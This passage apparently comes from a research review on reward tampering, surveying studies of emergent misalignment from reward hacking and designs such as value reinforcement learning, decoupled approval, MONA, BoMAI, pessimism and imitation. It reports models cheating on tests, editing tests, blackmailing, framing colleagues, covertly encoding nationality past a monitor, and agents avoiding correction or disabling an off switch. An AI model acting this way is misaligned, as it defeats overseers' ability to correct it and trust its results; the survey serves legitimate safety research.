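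The models learned to cheat, and they also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to wider bad behavior "emergent misalignment".

Anthropic reduced the spread by preventing the cheating, varying its safety training more, and using inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe the cheating as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to behave badly elsewhere, presumably because cheating with permission doesn't teach it to be the sort of model that breaks rules. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the remedies.

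They also ran their own test on Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which correct programs would fail. A model could pass only by stopping the program early or hard-coding the expected answers. For comparison, they trained other models on the same problems with these loopholes closed. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated office work. Models that had permission to cheat behaved about as well as those that had never learned how.

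Jose and Stastny then tried to give this permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to praise reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

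*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports less consistent results from experiments with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models generally learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, even though the instructions also told them not to cheat. But in the four worst of these runs, the overall rate of misaligned behavior was only 4% to 6%. A large part of the increase in misaligned behavior came from one test, in which a model can frame a colleague to expand its own role. One small model framed the colleague 65% of the time after learning the tricks from documents, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of ordinary questions.

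Inoculation prompting didn't clearly help either. On two of the tests, including the one about the colleague, the worst behavior came from models trained with such prompts. These results don't overturn the other findings, because they come from a single set of runs on one small model, and Golechha and colleagues counted only clearly malicious behavior. They do suggest that how far misalignment spreads and how well the remedy works depend on the model and how researchers train it.

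### Which agents planned to tamper?

Cohen's agent forms a theory of where its reward comes from, gives up some reward to test it, and then protects the source it has found. The gridworld learners did none of this. A2C, Rainbow and PPO adjust an agent's behavior after rewards arrive, so those agents could learn the value of the bucket or the button only by using it. Africa and Ting's models graded their summaries generously before they were rewarded for it, and training pushed the grades higher. These agents fit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever the agent happens to do.

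The coding models in Golechha and colleagues' experiments could have planned to cheat, because they had studied documents about the tricks before trying them. They could describe the tricks, but they hardly ever used them if their instructions didn't mention them. Without that mention, two of the four models never learned to cheat during training, although cheating would have raised their reward. All four learned when the instructions described the tricks as well. If the models had been planning to get reward, they would not have needed this reminder.

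Denison and colleagues' models are harder to classify. They edited their reward though they had never been rewarded for doing so, so direct reinforcement can't be the whole explanation. They may have worked out that the edit would increase their reward, or they may have carried over a general habit of cheating. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always show which explanation is right. Golechha and colleagues found that some models tried to solve a problem honestly in their written reasoning and then submitted a cheat.

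The clearest examples of planned tampering are still the simulated agents of Majha and colleagues, which knew the layout of their grids and searched ahead for the best route. Some frontier models now reason about their graders before they act, so they resemble these planners more than the smaller models in most of these experiments do.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would seize power to protect a false reward. The gridworld agents had at most a few hundred steps, and nobody would have switched them off for using the bucket or the button, so they had no need to protect their reward. Both Jose and Stastny and Golechha and colleagues used the closest test, in which a model can resort to blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. Some models did so after learning to cheat, but the monitoring system had no connection to their reward.

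## Designs that change what the agent is trying to maximize

Tampering with the reward signal, for example by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera that determines it, helps an agent only if the agent's objective is the signal itself. Since about 2011, researchers have proposed agents with other objectives, such as ones based on the state of the world as the agent understands it, or on what the person giving the reward wants. Such an agent might still be able to tamper with the signal, but it would gain nothing by doing so. However, designers then have to specify the new objective, and they face most of the same difficulties in doing that.

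### Valuing the world instead of the picture

Hibbard begins by noting that people care about things they can't see. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight and silent, so Hibbard concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. That judgment came from a mental model shaped by past observations.

An agent can do something similar in two steps. It first uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment. It then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model, averaging over possible states when it is uncertain.

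In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that is reset at random every four steps. An agent with a delusion box gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it watches the real variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. If it uses the box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would have used it, because that agent's utility depends only on what it observes.

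Hibbard offers two examples, not a general proof. The examples also rely on some randomness in the environment. If the environment is fully predictable, an agent that has learned it no longer needs to observe it, though the agent has no reason to use the box either.

The harder problem is specifying which part of the agent's learned model the utility function should refer to. The designers write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they don't know what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests that they supply a specification, such as a description and photographs of a person called John Smith, and have a program look for a matching structure in the learned model. The program may find no match, or it may find the wrong one, such as the part of the model that predicts how John Smith looks on camera. With the wrong match, the agent would still be pursuing a proximal goal. Hibbard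 expects the designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write specifications that work.

### Treating reward as evidence, with a restriction

Designers who can't write a utility function might let the agent learn one from its rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person or program, such as a chess referee, that looks at the state of the world s and gives it a score according to the true utility function u*. The agent receives

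r = d(u*(s))

where d is the self-delusion function, which represents whatever the agent has done to its sensor. An honest sensor passes the score through unchanged. A sensor that the agent has fixed at 1 returns 1 for every score.

A chess example shows that learning from the reward doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. The agent can steer toward a neutral position or a lost one. It thinks there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability that it is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. On these beliefs, losing is worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should avoid it.

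But suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for a loss is compatible only with the view that losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of this and concludes that it has done very well. It foresees this, so it gives the plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, because receiving a reward of r rules out every utility function that gives the state a different value. The agent therefore always ends up believing that the state is worth r.

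Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions by comparing two of its predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive the reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, on its present beliefs about utility functions, that s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r

If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to receive a reward of 1, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 probability that losing is worth 1, so the rule excludes this plan. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3 and the rule allows the plan, but the agent values the loss at −1/3 and prefers the neutral position.

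Under this rule, the agent cannot expect its evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, but it can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. You get evidence that there is milk from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look.

The designers don't need to list the actions that count as tampering. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

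The agent needs initial beliefs about utility that agree with its reward predictions whenever its sensor is accurate. In the simulation, the researchers could recover these beliefs from a list of ten candidate utility functions and two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. This fits the finding of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues that an agent can't tell which rewards are false from rewards alone, but can with the help of a trustworthy source. The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so extending it to a long series of actions remained an open problem.

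### An agent that can rewrite its goal

Both proposals put the goal inside the agent, where a capable agent might be able to change it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 forever. Whether the agent types that command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

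Suppose the agent gets an average utility of 0.5 per step by playing well. After the command it would have no reason to play well, and its old utility function would give its games only 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its options are worth:

| How the agent judges the future | Keep playing | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have by then | 50 | 100 |
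| By its present function, assuming that it will go on playing well | 50 | 50 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how its play will change | 50 | 10 |

Only the agent in the last row has a reason to leave its goal alone. The agent in the middle row is indifferent and might change its goal by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Hibbard had shown that a similar agent has at least one optimal plan that leaves its goal unchanged. The later result is stronger because it covers essentially every optimal plan.

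This agent doesn't need a penalty for modifying itself, so it can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. But the design protects only the agent's current goal. If its present utility function is "the reward I receive", as in the chess example, it will keep that goal and may still send itself false reports of victory. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will keep that too, and resist their attempts to correct the goal for the same reason that it doesn't type the command.

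### A test for incentives

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which designs remove an incentive to tamper. In these diagrams, a square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward it tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

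An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Otherwise, influencing it can't increase the agent's reward. Because influencing it might not increase the reward even when a path exists, the diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that there is one.

An ordinary reinforcement learner that can reach its reward function has two kinds of route:

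action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use only the upper one. They can remove the other by blocking the agent's access, which becomes harder as agents become more capable, or by changing which rewards the agent counts.

If something can affect a reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from it only by learning from it. The agent's only possible reason to influence it is therefore to make it more informative.

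### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = θ_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_R × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is set to +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by walking onto a certain tile. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so θ_D should be +1 and θ_R should be −1, but the settings start out reversed. A user standing on the agent's direct route will correct both settings if the agent passes, but the agent can also walk around the user.

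A standard reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it will receive under whatever settings are in force at the time. Under current reward function optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves, the agent scores every future state by the settings in force now. If k is the present step and S_t is the state at a later step t, the two totals are

standard: Σ R(S_t; θ_t)

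current: Σ R(S_t; θ_k)

Flipping a setting changes θ_t but not θ_k, so the second agent gains no direct reward from it.

Such an agent may contradict itself over time. It might push rocks into the goal area, then take them out again after a correction. One version of the agent foresees that its later decisions will follow the later settings. Another ignores this and plans as if its present settings would govern every decision it will ever make. If there is room in the goal area for one rock and one diamond, the three agents do as follows:

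| Agent | What it does | Reward per step by its own settings | Reward per step the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 and collects both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Current function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that foresees changes avoids the user because a correction would make its future self stop collecting rocks. By the designers' standard, it does worse than the agent that tampers. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to avoid the user, and once it has passed the user, its current settings are the right ones.

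In the chess example, foresight kept the agent from damaging its own goal, but here it makes the agent avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it. The agent that ignores changes won't seek correction either. It passes the user only because the user is in the way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks until somebody intervened.

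Some common algorithms may already differ in whether they take account of future changes. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action that looks best. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally take account of future changes and that Q-learning naturally ignores them. Engineers who chose between the two for speed could therefore also have affected how easy the agent is to correct.

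The result also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that foresees changes might also alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a version of the grid where the agent can push around the words that state the rule for reward. The standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. It earned more reward than the agent with the new objective but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The new agent estimated the value of rocks and diamonds separately and followed whichever estimate the current rule called for. This was possible because the researchers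 knew in advance that the reward could only be about rocks or diamonds.

### Planning for correction without steering it

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, so it might do something now that will be hard to undo once its goal changes. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for agents that plan for corrections but have no reason to influence what those corrections will be.

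A direct learner tries to maximize the reward function the user intended. It can't alter that function, so it treats whatever the user tells it as evidence. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

In the other, counterfactual design, the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking up to the user and staying there. It predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Bribing the user would gain it nothing, because the user in the imagined history never receives the bribe.

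Both agents may still want more information than people want to give. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

The direct learner also needs the designers to specify how likely a user with each possible goal would be to give each correction. It can't learn these probabilities from its data, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers get them wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent can learn how users behave, but it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the imagined history. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making either agent ignore future changes to its learning process, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing a process that doesn't work.

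### What the reward function sees

None of these changes to the reward function stops the agent from putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. If the function scores pictures, an agent that uses its current function to evaluate the pictures it expects to see will still give that photograph a high score.

To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea by letting the reward function read the agent's belief state, the summary of past observations that the agent uses to make predictions. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can tape small pictures of diamonds to its lens. If the reward depends on what the agent sees, its best plan is to fill its view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. The pictures are useless if the reward depends instead on where the agent believes the diamonds are.

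This works only if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds. In the grid, tracking them helps the agent predict what it will see, because adding a fifth picture clears the lens and reveals the real diamonds again. If the pictures could never come off, an agent trained only to predict its observations might have no use for information about the real diamonds.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first model would reward the second for believing the floor is dirty. Retraining a model could also reverse the order. Even if the encoding never changed, the agent could look for belief states that the function misreads, which would be gaming the reward function rather than tampering with it.

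### Asking about one action while taking another

A simpler proposal doesn't require the agent to have a model of the world, let alone a readable one. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent independently sample two actions from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the action the supervisor rated.

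Suppose the supervisor's honest score is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to every score the agent receives. Ordinary training scores the action the agent has just taken, so working gets 1, tampering gets 10, and the agent learns to tamper. With two separate actions, let p be the probability that the action it carries out is tampering. The average scores are

asking about working: 1 + 10p

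asking about tampering: 0 + 10p

Working always scores 1 higher, because tampering inflates both scores equally. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of corruption does not affect the average update.

The supervisor doesn't have to recognize tampering or mark it down. But the proof holds only if the corruption is the same whatever the agent asks about. Suppose instead that, once the agent has tampered, the supervisor scores tampering 10 and everything else 0. The average scores are then 1 − p for working and 10p for tampering, so training favors tampering when p is above 1 in 11. An agent that rarely tampers would still learn to stop, but one that tampers 10% of the time would learn to do it more.

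Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world built for studying tampering. Agents trained with standard algorithms tampered, while those trained with decoupled approval performed well on the task without tampering.

However, the supervisor's job is difficult. The agent considers only its next approval score, so that score has to reflect all the long-term consequences of an action. The supervisor must also judge those consequences without seeing them, since the agent may never carry out the action it asks about.

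### Inferring the goal from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't use a reward signal. The agent watches people act, assumes their actions serve some goal, infers that goal and pursues it. This goes further than imitation learning, in which an agent only copies what people do.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a two-player game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. Researchers now call such games assistance games. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a reward function written by designers. The robot treats the function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, and is careful in situations they may not have considered, such as a new type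 of terrain.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) restates a well-known argument that such a robot would have a reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 if they are well informed, because they will stop the plan if it is bad.

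The robot's willingness to defer depends on how it rates the person's judgment against its own. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good and thinks the person decides wrongly one time in ten, going ahead is worth 0.90 and deferring is worth 0.85, so it would do better to disable the switch. A robot that has learned a great deal about people, or wrongly thinks it has, may stop deferring to them.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan while unsure of its goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the first method that scales to complicated settings. The method uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and rewards. In a Minecraft building task with more than 10^400 possible goals, its assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or model-free reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions human participants had to take.

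What the robot learns from an action depends on how it thinks people choose their actions. If a person loses a game of chess, the robot could infer that they wanted to win and played badly, or that they wanted to lose and played well. It can't tell which without further assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by having the robot interpret each action in light of the human's whole policy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a person may have no single utility function to learn if some of their values can't be weighed against each other, but it accepts that assistance games produce systems that defer to correction.

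Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when the human and the assistant each have a limited view, even the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations. The assistant shares the human's goal, so it isn't tampering for its own benefit, and people can't take such interference as proof that an assistant has the wrong objective.

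### Does the ambiguity come back?

Cohen argues that having an agent infer its goal from human behavior only moves the tampering problem to the machine that records human actions and sends the agent the data. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes a distal reading of that data, in which people acted to bring about generally good results, and a proximal reading, in which they acted to get human-like actions into the machine, which their actions also reliably did. An agent that accepted the proximal reading would take over the machine to make sure that such actions kept arriving, and before that it would have a reason to test which reading was right.

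Cohen concedes that an agent might find the proximal reading less plausible here than in the case of reward. One possible reason is that that reading explains people's behavior badly. Suppose the agent watches someone make soup. If the person wants soup, each of their actions might have a probability of 0.5. If they only want human-like actions on record, any of ten ordinary actions would do equally well, so each would have a probability of 0.1. After ten actions, the evidence would favor the soup hypothesis by 5^10, or nearly 10 million, to one. With the box and the camera, by contrast, both hypotheses predicted every reward equally well.

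One could repair the proximal reading by supposing that the person wanted a recording of somebody making soup. This predicts the data just as well as the original hypothesis, but it should always be more complicated, because it contains everything in that hypothesis plus a clause about the recording. In the camera case, nobody could be sure that the proximal reading was more complicated. People also make soup when nothing is recording them, so an agent that found the dirty dishes would have evidence against the repaired version too.

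Defenders can also cite Everitt and colleagues' analysis of direct learners, in which an agent that knows that human behavior is only evidence about a goal gains nothing by faking the evidence. But that agent has the right interpretation built in, and Cohen asks whether an agent that had to work out the interpretation for itself would get it right. For a building task, designers can leave "having actions recorded" off the list of possible goals. For an agent meant to serve people in general, they would need a list that includes whatever people might want but still excludes having actions recorded.

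Everitt and Hutter also think that inverse reinforcement learning in its simplest form has the same flaw as their unrestricted chess agent, which faked its evidence to point to an easily satisfied goal. They expected that their restriction on actions could be adapted to prevent this, but they had not worked out how.

### Could developers build these agents now?

Most of these designs assume that the agent has one part for predicting the world and another for scoring the outcomes it predicts, and that designers can choose what goes into the scoring part. Large neural networks usually lack this division. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think most model-based algorithms could be converted to current reward function optimization relatively easily, but algorithms without a model may be harder to convert.

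Developers have one thing the method needs, a reward function they can run on demand, because they can score a language model's answer with a program or a second model. It is harder to make the trained model use that function to choose its actions. If a coding model edits its tests so that they pass, and the training program bases the reward on the result, training will make the model more likely to edit tests again, whatever objective the developers had in mind. Developers can get part of the method's benefit by keeping a copy of the original tests where the model can't reach it and scoring the finished program with that copy. Editing the tests would then not raise the reward, though the model could still look for flaws in the original ones.

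Hibbard's utility functions and belief-based rewards would require developers to find the activity inside a network that represents a clean floor or a healthy person. Researchers can already locate some representations, such as the one for a grader in Claude Fable 5. Rewarding a model for such a representation is riskier than reading it, because training might teach the network to produce the activity even when the floor is dirty.

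Value reinforcement learning requires even more. The agent needs two explicit sets of probabilities, one for the rewards it will receive and one for the true value of its states, and ordinary training does not produce two such sets.

Developers already use a limited form of goal inference when they train language models on human ratings. They typically assume that people usually pick the answer they prefer, and do so more reliably when they prefer it strongly. This assumption doesn't account for ratings that the model has manipulated, so a model trained this way would learn from a flattered or deceived rater as if the rating were sincere.

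Decoupled approval is the easiest of these methods to add to existing training, since it changes only which action gets scored. It suits tasks where a supervisor can judge a proposed action by reading it, but it is a poor fit for much of today's training on code, where the score comes from running the program.

Even a perfect objective would not settle Turner's question of what goal a trained network ends up with. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the objective that the training process optimizes, and leave aside the case where the trained model becomes an optimizer with its own goal. Their proofs therefore apply only to agents that choose actions by the objective in the diagram. A developer who trained a network on that objective would still have to check whether the network had adopted it.

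## Designs that limit how far or how boldly the agent optimizes

Another way to prevent tampering is to keep the reward and make one of the six assumptions in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument false. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen calls this the most promising source of new ideas for AI safety. Most of the resulting designs make the agent somewhat less useful, because the planning that makes tampering attractive also makes an agent good at its job.

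### Short horizons

Assumption 4 says that the agent can find out where its reward comes from without giving up much reward. A short horizon makes this false. In the earlier example with the sheet of paper, an agent that thought the distal and proximal models equally likely needed more than eight further steps for the test to be worthwhile. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would therefore skip the test. It would also gain nothing from a takeover that takes more than five steps to complete, since the rewards would come too late to count.

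Designing an agent to care only about its next reward prevents tampering only if tampering takes time. Africa and Ting proved that such an agent will still tamper if a single action is enough.

Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would try to take over the world to get more reward in the next hour, but lengthening the horizon makes him nervous. If a timer ends the hour, the agent could break the timer and keep collecting rewards that count. Designers would then have to consider how long breaking the timer takes, which could be much less time than seizing control of the world. A discount factor may be safer in this respect because it is part of the agent's own calculation and doesn't rely on an outside device to signal that time is up.

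A short-sighted agent will neglect work whose rewards come late. But Cohen points out that such an agent can still learn from its whole history while caring only about the rewards in its current episode.

### Locking the operator in

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short horizon with physical isolation to make assumption 5 false. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), is in a sealed room with a human operator.

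BoMAI can act only by displaying text on a screen to an operator, who is inside the box and types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The operator therefore can't do anything outside until all the rewards for the episode are final. In older proposals for boxing an AI, the person reading its messages is outside the box and can act for it in the world while it is still collecting reward.

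The agent also needs a safe way to explore, so in some episodes a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses all its actions. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the episode, capped at 1. In their later paper on the design, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less. The proof relies on the agent starting with finite uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn from the mentor in total.

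The safety result relies on the memory penalty and the unproven condition described earlier, and it also covers only the agent's eventual behavior. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

BoMAI is useful only through what its operator understands, and it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can correct such mistakes. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can ask the agent for the best argument against its next solution.

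They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. This assumes the operator recognizes the threat and thinks clearly. The agent is also indifferent to what happens after the episode, so a persuasive but wrong answer could still do a lot of harm if the operator acted on it.

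Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

### Short-sighted training for language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that researchers can use with existing models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it:

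r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward plus an approval score a₁, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

r₁ + a₁

The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the overseer. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that would succeed several steps later unless the overseer approves of the first step.

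Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a small grid.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, high measured reward, bad programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | About the best decisions possible without nationality |
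| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | The agent blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | The agent pushes in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way rarely set off the monitor, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The monitor probably had little to do with this, because the model still encoded nationality in the tone in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

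The camera task is a small version of Cohen's broken clock. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera's view has time to push in another. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the trick increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The main experiment calculated the agent's best policy directly from the rules of the grid, so it shows how the incentive changes with the horizon, but not whether an agent would discover the trick.

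MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a step without seeing its result. One variation of the loan task based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. The summaries began to convey nationality again, because the agent could now earn approval by influencing the frozen model.

The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just prints the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Even with the incentive for long-term planning removed from training, the trained network might have picked up long-term goals elsewhere.

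The drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn brilliant strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For this reason, they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

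### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent violates assumption 2, that the agent weighs its uncertainty rationally. Cohen's version judges each plan by whichever plausible model makes that plan look worst, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad.

Suppose an agent has three plausible models, and all of them predict a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work. If the agent puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera, the first model predicts a reward of 1, the second 0.8, and the third 0 because people switch the agent off. An ordinary agent that is 90% sure of the first model would use the paper, since it expects a reward of at least 0.9. A pessimistic agent uses the lowest prediction, 0, so it does the honest work instead.

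Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that does maximize its expected reward. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives a probability q to getting −L forever, the average reward it can expect is at most

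(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. By this formula, it does so by the time q reaches 2/(L + 1), or 1 in 500 if L is 999.

For any event E that has never happened, an agent with AIXI's prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that everything will go on as before until E, and that every reward after E will be −L. This hypothesis fits all the past data, and its weight depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause E, and only a mentor can do that. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required.

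If E is "the agent has altered its reward process" and no mentor would do that, the agent won't either. E must be something a program could recognize from the agent's history of actions and observations, but the designers don't have to write that program or even think of E.

The same caution also rules out good events that have never happened before. If no mentor can cure a disease, the agent may never try to cure it, because the first cure would be such an event.

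The mentors would also have to act often. In the schedule used for the main theorem, the agent hands control to a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, each time for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, a mentor would be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step, after 12 days, and 26% of the time around the billionth, after 32 years. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the mentors' share shrinks toward zero, but a practical version would need a schedule that reduces it much faster.

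They also acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes have built a similar but practical agent, called RAMBO, that trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to choose actions that earn high reward, and the other learns a model of the world that fits past data but gives those actions as little reward as possible. They tested it on fixed sets of recorded data. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says it is plausible that a scaled-up version would be both safe and superhuman, but no test at that scale supports this yet.

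### Imitation

Cohen would most like developers to ignore all his designs and use only imitation learning. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that. It doesn't choose plans for the reward they bring, so assumption 2 fails and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. Cohen adds that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an egregious error in predicting human behavior.

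Safety researchers disagree about this, as Cohen acknowledges. One worry is that a network trained to predict people might acquire goals of its own and imitate people accurately only while that served those goals. Its good record in training would then be no more reassuring than the good behavior of a patient reward maximizer.

A second worry applies even to a perfect imitator, because some people seek power and some build AI systems. An accurate copy of an ambitious engineer might build a reward maximizer because the engineer would. Developers could also run a million fast copies of one person, and we can infer little about what such a group could do from the fact that no individual has taken over the world. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for a few imitators doing ordinary work under supervision.

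The obvious cost is that imitation doesn't aim to do better than the people it copies.

### Choosing from the better part of human behavior

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, lies between imitation and maximization. The agent considers the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. With q at 10%, it acts as the person would in the best tenth of cases. It doesn't always choose the plan with the highest expected reward, so it too violates assumption 2.

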